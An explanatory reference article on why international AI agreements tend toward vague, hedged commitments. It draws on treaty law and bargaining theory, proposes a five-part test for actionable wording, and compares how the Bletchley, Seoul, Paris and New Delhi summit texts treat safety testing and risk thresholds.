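# Why international AI agreements end in vague commitments, and what makes them specific

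## What makes an international commitment actionable

International AI agreements are joint texts in which governments, companies or both set out how they intend to develop, use or supervise artificial intelligence. They have multiplied since November 2023, when governments issued a joint declaration at the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England. A few are treaties, but most are declarations, codes and pledges that no court enforces. The usual complaint is that they promise little an outsider could check. An *actionable commitment* is a promise that an outsider can check because it specifies who will do what, to what measurable standard, by when, and who will verify it.

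Whether a commitment is actionable does not depend on whether it is legally binding. Some treaties contain duties so general that nobody could show a state had broken them, while some non-binding texts are very precise.

### The kinds of agreement

A treaty is an agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that its parties intend to be binding under international law, whatever its title. *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires US agencies to judge a document by its substance, even if it is called a memorandum or an exchange of letters. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on how to tell whether an agreement is binding. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026) reported for the commission's drafting committee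 that a clause declaring a text non-binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter, though other provisions may contradict it.

A text's vocabulary is the quickest clue to whether it is binding. The United States told the Commission that its negotiators reserve "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts. It also cited a treaty-law textbook that says most states use a milder word such as "will" when they do not want a treaty. For the same reason, the US government objects to calling a non-binding text an "agreement", though the Commission and most people use that word more loosely.

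A summit declaration is a joint statement that leaders or ministers issue at the end of a meeting. According to *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, governments use such documents to announce the results of talks, state common positions and make political commitments to one another. A code of conduct usually describes in more detail how a group, often companies in one industry, should behave. Members follow it voluntarily unless a statute gives it legal effect.

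A voluntary company pledge is a firm's promise about its own conduct, often made at a government's invitation. It falls outside the law of treaties, however precisely it is worded. Under the US rules, only states, their agencies and intergovernmental organisations can be parties to an international agreement. The Commission's drafting committee also chose to exclude private entities from its work.

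Lawyers often use *soft law* to mean agreed rules and principles that are not binding. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, also count binding texts with loose wording or weak enforcement as soft. Most AI agreements are soft law in the narrower sense. UN General Assembly resolutions are a mixed case, because the Assembly cannot legislate for states but can set up UN bodies and assign tasks to UN officials.

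### From first draft to adoption

One delegation, a coalition, the chair or the secretariat drafts a joint text, and usually shows it to others informally before formally proposing it. In environmental talks, according to the *Guide for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a handbook for new diplomats, the plenary (the meeting of all participants) then deals with the easy points and sends the hard ones to smaller contact groups. The United Nations' *The Process of Negotiation* explains that a facilitator in these groups takes delegations through the draft line by line, several times if necessary. UN talks on AI have followed a similar process.

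A delegation that objects to a word can ask the chair to put it in square brackets, which mark it as not yet agreed. Other delegations can add alternatives in their own brackets. The *Guide* gives a sample sentence about sending reports to a secretariat, with two possible dates and five possible verbs, ranging from "are urged to" and "may" to "must". Depending on which options remain, the sentence becomes a firm duty with a deadline or a suggestion. Negotiators then trade concessions to remove the brackets, and the *Guide* warns that a delegation can keep its "shall" but lose the substance of what follows it.

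The closing sessions of large conferences often run into the night, and the *Guide* says a good negotiator is ready for long hours and is in the building when the important discussions happen. Delegations of one or two people cannot follow every group, and the other side will take their silence on a passage as acceptance.

Many bodies adopt texts under a *consensus rule*, under which a text passes only if no participant objects. UN committees can fall back on a vote when consensus fails. Chairs may also use a silence procedure, in which they circulate a final draft that stands unless someone objects before a deadline. Governments had 72 hours to object to a draft of the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital cooperation, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024)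 reports that more than ten states objected under the silence procedure before the UN adopted the compact that September.

The successive drafts are public for one AI text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists an elements paper in February, which summarized views before any wording was proposed, a "zero draft" in March, and four revisions by mid-July. Paragraph 8, on what the dialogue should lead to, changed in each of the last three revisions and again before adoption.

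The second revision, which the United Nations (2025) issued on 4 June, called for a "substantive chapter" on AI governance in the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. Three weeks later, the draft went further and called for a separate resolution on AI governance, to be adopted before that review. By 17 July, the draft called only for negotiations on a declaration of "common understandings". Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors who led the talks, put this version under a silence procedure, with objections due by one o'clock the next afternoon. The wording changed again before the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August. Under the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second dialogue will hold "consultations" to agree on common understandings.

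The wording did not weaken steadily or in every respect. The June draft that included the chapter named nobody to write it. The adopted paragraph names the people responsible, but what they have to deliver shrank between late June and August.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, gave lawyers and political scientists a common way to describe such differences. They split "legalization", their word for how law-like an arrangement is, into three dimensions:

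- *Obligation* means that a rule legally binds states or other actors, so that others can judge their behaviour under the rules and procedures of international law.
- *Precision* means that the rule defines without ambiguity the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids.
- *Delegation* means that third parties have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

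Each dimension is a scale. Precision, for example, ranges from commitments so vague that nobody can determine whether a party has complied to commitments that leave only narrow questions of interpretation. A commitment can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is a treaty, but most of its substantive commitments are general exhortations. Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament, but sets no date and requires no result.

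An agreement can also be precise without being binding. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding, but Abbott and colleagues rate it as moderately precise. They find Agenda 21, the environmental action plan from the 1992 Rio conference, highly elaborated, although its drafters clearly did not mean it to be law. A vague agreement can also lead to a specific one, as when governments followed the ozone convention two years later with the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed binding rules.

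In legal practice, how specific a commitment is and whether it is binding are harder to separate. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, an undertaking in very general terms, with no objective criteria for performance, does not normally count as an international agreement, because such terms most often reflect an intent not to be bound. The regulation's example is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system". Some articles of the UN Charter are just as general but are binding because the parties intended them to be. Vague wording is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a commitment isn't binding.

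Delegation can make up for imprecision. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community had broad rules on competition, and over the years the Community's courts and officials turned them into a detailed body of law. Most international arrangements have no such institutions. *The Concept of Legalization* observes that in these arrangements, imprecise norms are mostly interpreted by the actors they are meant to govern. A government that signs a loosely worded summit declaration can therefore decide for itself what it promised and whether it has delivered.

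A precise rule can demand very little, sometimes less than a vague one. If motorists normally drive at 50 miles an hour and take "slowly" to mean ten less, a sign saying "drive slowly" would slow them to 40, while a 55-mile-an-hour limit would not slow them at all.

### The five-part test

Since most AI agreements are non-binding, the obligation scale does little to tell them apart. The *five-part test*, this reference's own tool, leaves obligation aside and turns the other two dimensions into questions about a single sentence:

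1. **Owner:** which state, company, office or person is answerable for it?
2. **Act:** what will the owner do that someone else could observe?
3. **Measure:** how much must the owner do, or at what level of some quantity does the duty begin?
4. **Deadline:** by when?
5. **Checker:** who, other than the owner, will establish whether it happened?

The first four questions break precision into parts. The fifth requires only modest delegation, because a checker can simply monitor and publish the results, without any power to punish anyone or rule on what the text means.

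Two invented sentences on incident reporting show how the test works. The first is in the style of a summit declaration:

> We recognise the importance of timely reporting of serious AI incidents and encourage all stakeholders to explore appropriate mechanisms for sharing information.

The second might come from a company pledge:

> The chief safety officer of each signatory company will report to the national AI safety institute, within 72 hours of discovery, any incident in which the company's AI system enters an outside computer system without permission. The institute will inspect the company's incident log once a year and publish a list of any late or missing reports.

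The declaration fails on all five parts. "All stakeholders" could mean governments, companies, universities and the public, so no specific party has to do anything. One meeting would count as exploring, so a signatory could comply without ever reporting an incident. The declaration also doesn't define "serious", put a number on "timely", set a deadline or name anyone to check compliance.

The pledge specifies an owner (the safety officer), an act (the report), a threshold (unauthorised entry), a deadline (72 hours) and a checker (the institute). The yearly inspection matters because an institute that only received reports could identify late ones but would not know about incidents that were never reported.

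The pledge uses "will" and has no legal force. Putting it in a treaty with "shall" would make it binding but would not change the result of the test. A clause such as "the Parties shall recognise the importance of reporting" would also be binding, but it still would not require any specific action.

International commitments are often only partly actionable. In paragraph 3 of its 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to recommend 40 panel members, with at most two of the same nationality or affiliation. The request specifies who must act, what he must do and how to measure the result, and the Assembly can check that result because it appoints the members. But the paragraph gives no date, only the phrase "in a time-bound manner". Paragraph 11, on funding, is much weaker. The Assembly "encourages" states, companies, foundations and other donors "in a position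 to do so" to support the work, which lets each donor decide whether the request applies to it.

A commitment can satisfy all five parts without being ambitious. For example, a company could promise to publish one page on safety by 31 December and have an auditor confirm that it did.

### How a sentence loses its owner

The simplest way to avoid saying who must act is to use the passive voice, as when "companies will report incidents" becomes "incidents should be reported". Addressing a long list of parties, or "all stakeholders", has much the same effect because each can wait for the others. A collective subject is harder to spot because "we will publish our evaluations" sounds like a commitment. But if one of twenty signatories publishes nothing, it is unclear whether that signatory or the whole group has broken the promise. The wording "each signatory will publish its evaluations" makes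 it clear that the signatory has.

A commitment can name who is responsible and still use a verb that requires no action from them. The glossary of the *Guide for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* defines "recognising" as acknowledging something, and "taking into consideration" as acknowledging it "with little intention to take further action". It lists "organise a workshop" as a common fallback when parties cannot agree on action. Other phrases are *hedges*, which loosen a duty without removing it. Negotiators sometimes have good reasons to use hedges, but hedges weaken the commitment whatever the reason.

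| Wording | What goes missing |
|---|---|
| "should be reported", "efforts will be made" | The owner |
| "all stakeholders", "relevant actors" | Any single owner |
| "we", "the international community" | Each signatory's own share of the duty |
| "recognise", "note", "take into consideration" | The act |
| "explore", "consider", "organise a workshop" | An act with a result |
| "as appropriate", "where necessary" | A fixed trigger, since each party decides when the duty applies |
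| "to the extent practicable" | The measure, since each party sets its own limit |
| "shall endeavour", "strive to" | The result, since an attempt is enough |
| "towards", "with a view to" | The end point, and often the date |

Such phrases are also common in binding law. Members of the International Monetary Fund need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, as *The Concept of Legalization* notes. Under the UN climate convention, governments may weigh their own development priorities before they act on greenhouse gases.

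A hedge weakens a commitment most when the party bound by it also decides what the hedge means. If a company must share test results "where appropriate" and the company judges what is appropriate, it has promised almost nothing. If a regulator or court makes that judgement instead, the phrase becomes a standard that someone else applies to the company.

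## Why bargaining between states produces vague text

Diplomats know how to write commitments that specify who must act, how progress will be measured and by when, but they often leave these details out. Political scientists have been trying to explain why since well before anyone negotiated over AI, mostly by studying talks on fisheries, pollution, trade and weapons, and one of their older explanations is the veto.

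### The least ambitious programme

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal, who was studying fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic, formulated the "law of the least ambitious programme". When an agreement needs everyone's consent, the parties will do only what the least enthusiastic of them accepts. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, list three assumptions behind it:

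- A decision needs the consent of every state to which it will apply.
- States judge proposals by the consequences they expect.
- Each state cares only about its own gains and losses.

Suppose five states are negotiating a rule on testing AI models before release. On a strictness scale from 0 to 10, the strictest rules they would accept are 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9. If all five must agree, the rule will be 1, because the most reluctant state will veto anything higher. If three votes are enough, the rule can be 6. If the group goes ahead without the most reluctant state but still requires unanimity, the rule will be 3.

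The example also shows a trade-off between *depth* (how much an agreement demands of its parties) and *breadth* (how many parties it has). Multiplying the two gives a crude measure of total effort. Five states at a depth of 1 give a total of 5, four at 3 give 12, three at 6 give 18, and two at 8 give 16, so the total is highest with three states.

But the multiplication treats all states as interchangeable. If the most reluctant state is home to most of the leading AI developers, a strict rule among three others may change little. Underdal allowed for this in 1998 by limiting the veto to "pivotal" parties, whose participation is indispensable. Even a superpower isn't always pivotal. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force without the United States.

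Underdal's law explains why rules are weak, but not why they are vague, since a rule of strictness 1 can still be precise. Rules become vague when the chair replaces the number with a phrase such as "appropriate testing". The states at 1 and 9 can each read "appropriate" as their own number, and all five states can sign. The eager government tells its voters that it has won a commitment to testing, while the reluctant one tells its companies that nothing will change. Both may prefer this to a published rule of 1, which would make the meeting look feeble.

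But the vague wording sets no minimum, so it mostly leaves each state doing what it would have done anyway. Under a rule of 1, outsiders could catch a state that did nothing, but under "appropriate testing" that state can claim to comply too. The other four won't necessarily test at 3, 6, 8 and 9 either, because those are the numbers each would accept if the others had to match it. A state that would go to 6 in a mutual deal may stop at 2 on its own, for fear that its companies will lose ground to foreign rivals.

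### When a veto does not weaken the text

Governments often seek consensus even where they could vote. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of environmental regimes, in which unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules that governments used in practice. Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that consensus in UN talks on AI can weaken the text until it contains only what every government will accept.

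Changing the decision rule can break a deadlock. European Community talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity in the late 1980s, and governments agreed on an ambitious standard after the Community moved to majority voting. Isolating the least ambitious government can also work. When the same governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants, that government was Britain. It made concessions after the others compensated its former allies and left it isolated.

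Unanimity can also protect an ambitious rule once it exists, because the party that most favors it can block its repeal. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions were in place, any one member could block their removal. This protection works only where a rule stays in force until the parties replace it, so it does little for a one-off summit declaration.

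Hovi and Sprinz's last objection is that whoever sets the order of voting can decide the outcome without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose two states both prefer either of two reforms to no reform, but one wants the stricter version and the other the milder one. If they vote on the stricter version first, the state that wants the milder one can safely veto it, knowing that the other state will accept the milder version. If they vote on the milder version first, the state that wants the stricter one can veto it and get the stricter version.

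### Bargaining harder over rules that last

A veto lets a state hold out, but holding out also hurts that state, which raises the question of how long it will do so. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states choosing between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. In the first phase, each holds out, despite the losses from delay, until one gives in. In the second, they carry out the deal, and each could gain in the short run by cheating.

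Earlier theorists had argued that cooperation is easier when states care about the future, because the threat of losing later benefits deters cheating. Fearon agreed, but showed that the same patience makes the first phase harder. States that expect to live with a deal for decades have more reason to fight over its terms. When neither side gives in at once, the model's expected delay is:

> (x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

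Here x − y is the yearly difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and r is the rate at which both discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more to a state than the worse one, and r is 10% a year. The states then have about a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average delay is one year. Halving r to 5% doubles the average delay and cuts the chance of agreement within a year to about 39%. These figures come from the model's slowest equilibrium, and in others the states settle sooner.

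Fearon's best evidence comes from trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the US negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community repeatedly let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon thinks they bargained hard because they expected the result to bind them.

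If states expect no deal to be enforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously. A government can hold out forever, or concede everything at once without intending to comply. US arms control policy in the 1950s was close to this. Washington could not monitor Soviet weapons, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles cared more about winning over public opinion than about reaching agreements. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s over atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could detect for itself.

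Fearon did not model vague wording, but the formula may explain why negotiators with a fixed closing date would choose it. If both sides can read the text their own way, x − y shrinks towards zero, and so does the expected delay. The model fits less well with the effort governments put into wording non-binding texts. Negotiators in the 2025 UN talks on an AI panel and dialogue kept rewriting one paragraph, although the resolution would not bind anyone to a policy on AI. Delegations probably expected the wording to shape later negotiations, which would give them a reason to contest it even without enforcement.

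### High compliance with shallow promises

Governments mostly keep their international promises, even though hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one. Some researchers concluded that enforcement matters little, and that most violations come from unclear wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that governments may comply because their promises are easy to keep. They compared the researchers' reasoning to that of a school board member who decides rehearsals are useless because an orchestra with 75% fewer of them makes no more mistakes than a rival, without checking whether the orchestra switched to easier music.

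States choose which promises to make, so they can promise what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They show why deeper treaties are harder to enforce with an example of two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100%. A threat to retaliate for two periods can sustain a 5% cut. Even a threat to retaliate forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cuts get deeper.

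Several well-known agreements look shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions under the Montreal Protocol came before governments had ratified it. Governments reached consensus on the Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased.

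Downs and colleagues admit that some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War required deep cuts without enforcement provisions. They answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so earlier Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. They may be right, but this answer makes their theory hard to refute, since changed politics could explain almost any deep treaty that works without enforcement.

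Oil tankers offer a useful case for anyone drafting a commitment. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at several times the limit. Governments then required tankers to install separate ballast tanks, which keep ballast water away from the oil. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Port inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, whereas nobody had been able to see the discharges at sea. Because the new rule also carried a penalty, the case does not show that a requirement inspectors could check would have been enough by itself.

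### A chair who chooses how vague to be

Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, built a model in which negotiators decide how precise a text will be. A "moderator", who represents the agreement's interests, wants countries to cut pollution but also wants to avoid visible failures to comply, which would damage the agreement's prestige. Each country knows how well its own administration works, but the other countries don't. After the talks, each government proposes a policy, and a decisive group at home accepts or rejects it.

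In the model, the precision of the text, a, runs from 0 (completely vague) to 1 (completely precise). Each government settles on a policy between the one it would choose alone and the one that would be best for the whole group of parties, adjusted for its administrative capacity. The weight on the group's policy is ar ÷ (1 + ar), where r is how much the government cares about its reputation abroad relative to pleasing voters at home. When the text is completely vague, the weight is zero, and each government does what it would have done without an agreement. If a government cares equally about both audiences, even a completely precise text gives a weight of one half, which moves it only halfway toward the group's policy.

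In the model, when most of the countries have capable administrations, a more precise text can attract more parties because each expects the others to keep their commitments, but precision drives countries away when capacity is spread evenly. In that second case, the more the moderator worries about visible non-compliance, the vaguer the best text becomes. A host government that needs its summit to succeed is in much the same position as the moderator.

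Kassab and Zaki then scored five ozone and climate agreements from 0 to 2 on each of six features, including numerical targets, monitoring and sanctions. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols each scored 10 out of 12, the Paris Agreement scored 5, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the UN climate convention each scored 4. Using country data from 1980 to 2018, they found that vagueness was associated with less ratification and higher carbon dioxide emissions.

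Neither result is strong. Each country's vagueness score counts only the agreements it has ratified, so ratification is on both sides of the equation. The link with emissions is statistically significant only when the analysis includes institutional differences, and two of the five agreements are about ozone rather than climate. Some of the scores are also odd. The Vienna Convention gets full marks for a clear implementation mechanism, but the far more detailed Montreal Protocol does not.

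Larger studies that Kassab and Zaki review reached the opposite conclusion about participation. In a 2013 study of 211 environmental treaties, Bernauer and colleagues found that precise obligations deterred countries from joining, though clear monitoring provisions did not. Spilker and Koubi, who studied 160 countries and 220 agreements, also found that more demanding designs reduced ratification. Negotiators who fear that precise duties will keep countries from signing therefore have some evidence for that concern.

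### Causes other than the veto

Governments often leave out a threshold because they do not know where to set it. Chatham House argues that most regulators lack the staff and computing power to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time) and rely on what developers tell them. A government that cannot estimate what a threshold would cost or prevent will find it safer to write "appropriate" than to name a number. But uncertainty about the technology justifies only some omissions, since a state can promise that its AI institute will publish a risk assessment by June without knowing what the assessment will conclude.

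Negotiators may also lack the authority to be specific. Klabbers (2025) remarks in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing* that national representatives often have unclear instructions, contradictory ones or none at all. For such a delegate, accepting a phrase like "recognise the importance of" carries almost no risk, unlike accepting a new deadline late at night.

After delegates negotiate a treaty, others at home have to accept it. A negotiator who expects opposition in parliament will want wording that lets the government say it need not change the law. Fearon also lists the time needed to build a domestic coalition as an ordinary cause of delay. Ratification cannot explain vague summit declarations, because legislatures don't vote on them, although several ministries may have to approve the text.

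Perhaps the most general cause of vague text is that naming who must carry out a commitment also shows who will bear the burden. Goldstein and Martin, whose 2000 work Kassab and Zaki discuss, argued that vague language hides how an agreement distributes gains and losses, while precise language reveals it and leads to disputes. The Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets for the United States but none for China, and the United States did not ratify it. In an AI agreement, "we support independent testing" commits nobody to paying, but if the text were changed to "each developer will pay for independent testing", particular companies would expect a bill.

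Chatham House's account of each party's interests fits this explanation. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from international limits. China will not accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies resist costly transparency and testing rules because the market rewards secrecy and speed. All three can endorse safety as a goal, but they object to text that would require them to act or let others inspect their work.

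### The case for vague wording

Diplomats also use vagueness deliberately. They call it *constructive ambiguity*, meaning wording that parties with incompatible positions can all accept so that they can act together on the rest. *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021) examines its use in UN Security Council resolutions on the use of force, including Resolution 1441 on Iraq. In November 2002 the Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and warned of "serious consequences", but did not settle whether states needed another decision before using force. The ambiguity secured a unanimous vote and helped get weapons inspectors back into Iraq, but it postponed the dispute by only a few months. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, relying partly on the resolution, and other governments denied that it authorized the invasion.

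Klabbers argues that the usual picture of a treaty as a meeting of minds fits a simple sale by one state to another, but not a complicated undertaking among many. He prefers a phrase from the lawyer Philip Allott, who called treaties "disagreement reduced to writing". On this view, much of treaty law, such as the rules on reservations and interpretation, exists to manage disputes that the parties never resolved. A vague clause may then accurately record how far they agreed, and demanding precision would leave them with no text.

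Klabbers, drawing on the legal philosopher Samantha Besson, distinguishes disagreements over interests from disagreements over values. States can often settle disagreements over interests with money or concessions elsewhere, but it is hard to find a midpoint between two views of what is right. Governments that disagree about who should pay for testing can bargain over a figure, but loose wording may be the only way to keep them in the same agreement when they disagree about whether the state may censor what a chatbot tells its citizens.

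Defenders of vague wording also argue that precise rules for AI become outdated quickly. Within a year, a threshold based on today's models may miss dangerous systems or burden harmless ones, and amending an international agreement is slow. General wording can cover techniques that nobody foresaw at signing. It also lets each government choose methods that its own administration can carry out, which is useful if outsiders know little about that administration.

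States can get some of this freedom without vague duties. *Flexibility in International Agreements* (Helfer, 2013) compares flexibility clauses to insurance because they let a state revise, readjust or even renounce its commitments if cooperation turns out badly. For example, a precise text can fix a threshold for two years, name a body to update it and let a party leave on six months' notice. The pace of technical change is therefore a better reason to make a threshold easy to revise than to leave it out.

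Parties can also agree on exact conduct while leaving their reasons vague. Klabbers mentions the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "incompletely theorized agreements", in which judges can agree on how to decide a case but not on why. Governments could agree to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours even if one fears rogue AI, another fears fraud and a third mainly wants information about its rivals.

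Defenders of vague wording can also cite the ozone convention, which led to the Montreal Protocol. Moving from vague to specific terms depends on giving someone the job of filling the gaps, whether a court, a secretariat or a scheduled conference. Otherwise, the disagreement can stay in the text indefinitely.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they lead one to expect from the drafts, the final text and the years that follow.

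| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Veto (Underdal) | Duties get stricter when the most reluctant party leaves or loses its veto | A small group of willing states writes equally weak duties |
| Lasting stakes (Fearon) | Talks drag on over durable, enforceable duties, while unenforceable texts pass quickly | Governments fight for months over wording they expect to have no effect |
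| Shallow promises (Downs and colleagues) | Parties comply well with duties that match what they already do, and deep duties need enforcement | Parties change course under a text that nobody enforces |
| Prestige of the host or chair (Kassab and Zaki) | The chair's own drafts get looser as the closing date approaches | A host accepts a failed meeting or a shorter list of signatories |
| Technical uncertainty | Thresholds are missing, but owners and dates remain | Owners and dates disappear as well |
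| Delegates without instructions | Delegates fall back on phrases from earlier texts | Delegates accept new figures or deadlines on the spot |
| Ratification at home | Exceptions match the domestic law or politics of particular states | The same exceptions appear in texts that need no ratification |
| Cost of naming an owner | Goals survive the drafting, while the names of those who must pay, act or submit to checks do not | Named states or companies accept expensive duties |
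| Constructive ambiguity | Later texts or a named body make the vague parts specific | The same phrases return year after year |

Several of these causes can operate in the same negotiation, and the final text rarely shows which mattered. Successive drafts are better evidence because they can show when a name or number was removed and sometimes who objected to it. Company pledges also help separate the causes. A firm that dislikes a pledge can usually refuse to sign without stopping the others from signing, so if the wording is still vague, a veto is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

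## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments issued nonbinding joint texts at four global AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. The number of states endorsing them roughly tripled. Promises on testing advanced AI models became more specific at the second summit, in Seoul, but do not appear in the later texts.

### Who signed and what they promised

| Summit | States that signed | United States | United Kingdom | China |
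|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 57 | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The European Union also signed at Bletchley Park, Seoul and New Delhi, and the European Commission signed in Paris.

The first text is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which New Zealand joined a year later. Its signatories agreed to identify and understand the risks of frontier models and "as appropriate act" on them. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and support an international research network, while each country wrote its own policies. The hedges "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear five times in total, and the only date set is for another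 meeting in 2024.

In Seoul, leaders and ministers issued separate texts. The leaders' declaration at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) supported the creation of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. A larger group of ministers then adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) and said they would now "focus on actionable items". They planned to write testing guidelines together and to define when a model's risks become severe. China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley Park, are also missing from the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand were added.

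The AI Action Summit in Paris produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The official list counts 58 states, but Estonia appears twice. UN bodies, research institutes and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, also signed. The signatories' priorities included access to AI, jobs, sustainability and international governance. Nine governments launched a platform for public-interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. The United States and Britain refused to sign, which drew most of the press attention. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had also signed at Bletchley Park, are not on the Paris list either.

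An Indian embassy's copy of the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi lists 87 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 countries and organisations. The endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States. On each of the summit's seven themes, they "recognize" or "take note of" at least one voluntary project, such as a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI applications or a playbook on workforce training. The declaration is about three pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

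### Safety testing in the four texts

Governments wrote about testing advanced models in the first two summit texts but not in the Paris and New Delhi texts. For those two, the table gives the nearest wording.

| Text | Wording | Owner | Act | Measure | Deadline | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Developers must ensure safety, "including through systems for safety testing" | Frontier developers as a group | Testing of an unspecified kind | None | None | None |
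| Seoul | Governments plan to "collaborate in establishing safety testing guidelines" | AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions" | Write guidelines, and share test data "as appropriate" | None | None | None |
| Paris | "continue the work on AI transparency" | "We" | None that an outsider could identify | None | None | None |
| New Delhi | Governments "recognize the development of" a voluntary platform for tools and benchmarks | None | None | None | None | None |

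At Bletchley Park, governments put most of the responsibility for testing on companies and gave themselves only an agenda item about developing "tools for safety testing". In Seoul, they took on some of the work and named the kind of institution that would do it. An outsider could later ask a safety institute to show the guidelines, while the Bletchley text contained nothing that could be checked this way. The Seoul ministers also recognised a growing role for themselves in promoting outside evaluations of dangerous models. This might have led to someone being made responsible for checking, but the ministers did no more than recognise the role.

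Smaller groups that did not include China dealt with testing separately. Ten states, the EU and ten companies issued the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) at Bletchley Park, and the same ten states and the EU issued the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Neither text is noticeably firmer than the summit declarations, which suggests that China's potential veto was not the main reason for the declarations' soft wording. The first begins by recognising "the importance of bringing together" governments and developers, and the second by affirming the importance of international coordination.

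The change from Seoul to New Delhi was abrupt and at least partly intended. The wording on testing became firmer between the first two summits and then disappeared within nine months of the second, and several governments wanted to talk about something else. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who led the US delegation in New Delhi, welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact", though he suspected that it was mostly cosmetic. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* also welcomed the Paris text's turn away from existential threats, because it gave more room to human rights, sustainability and the future of work.

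The Paris statement is therefore better described as a change of subject. It was more specific than its predecessors on some of its new subjects, since it named the nine founders of the public-interest platform. The New Delhi declaration is harder to defend in this way because it is vague on every subject, including the ones its host cared about most.

Leaders did not weaken the New Delhi declaration's wording on security at the last minute. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft that was circulated to member states nine days before leaders adopted the declaration. The draft's security paragraphs match the final ones word for word.

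### What became of the Seoul promise on thresholds

The most specific safety promise in any of the four texts concerned thresholds, the points at which a model's risks call for extra safeguards. The Seoul ministers wrote that they planned to work with companies, civil society groups and researchers to find the thresholds at which the risks from frontier models "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in France. They gave two examples of such capabilities: helping non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

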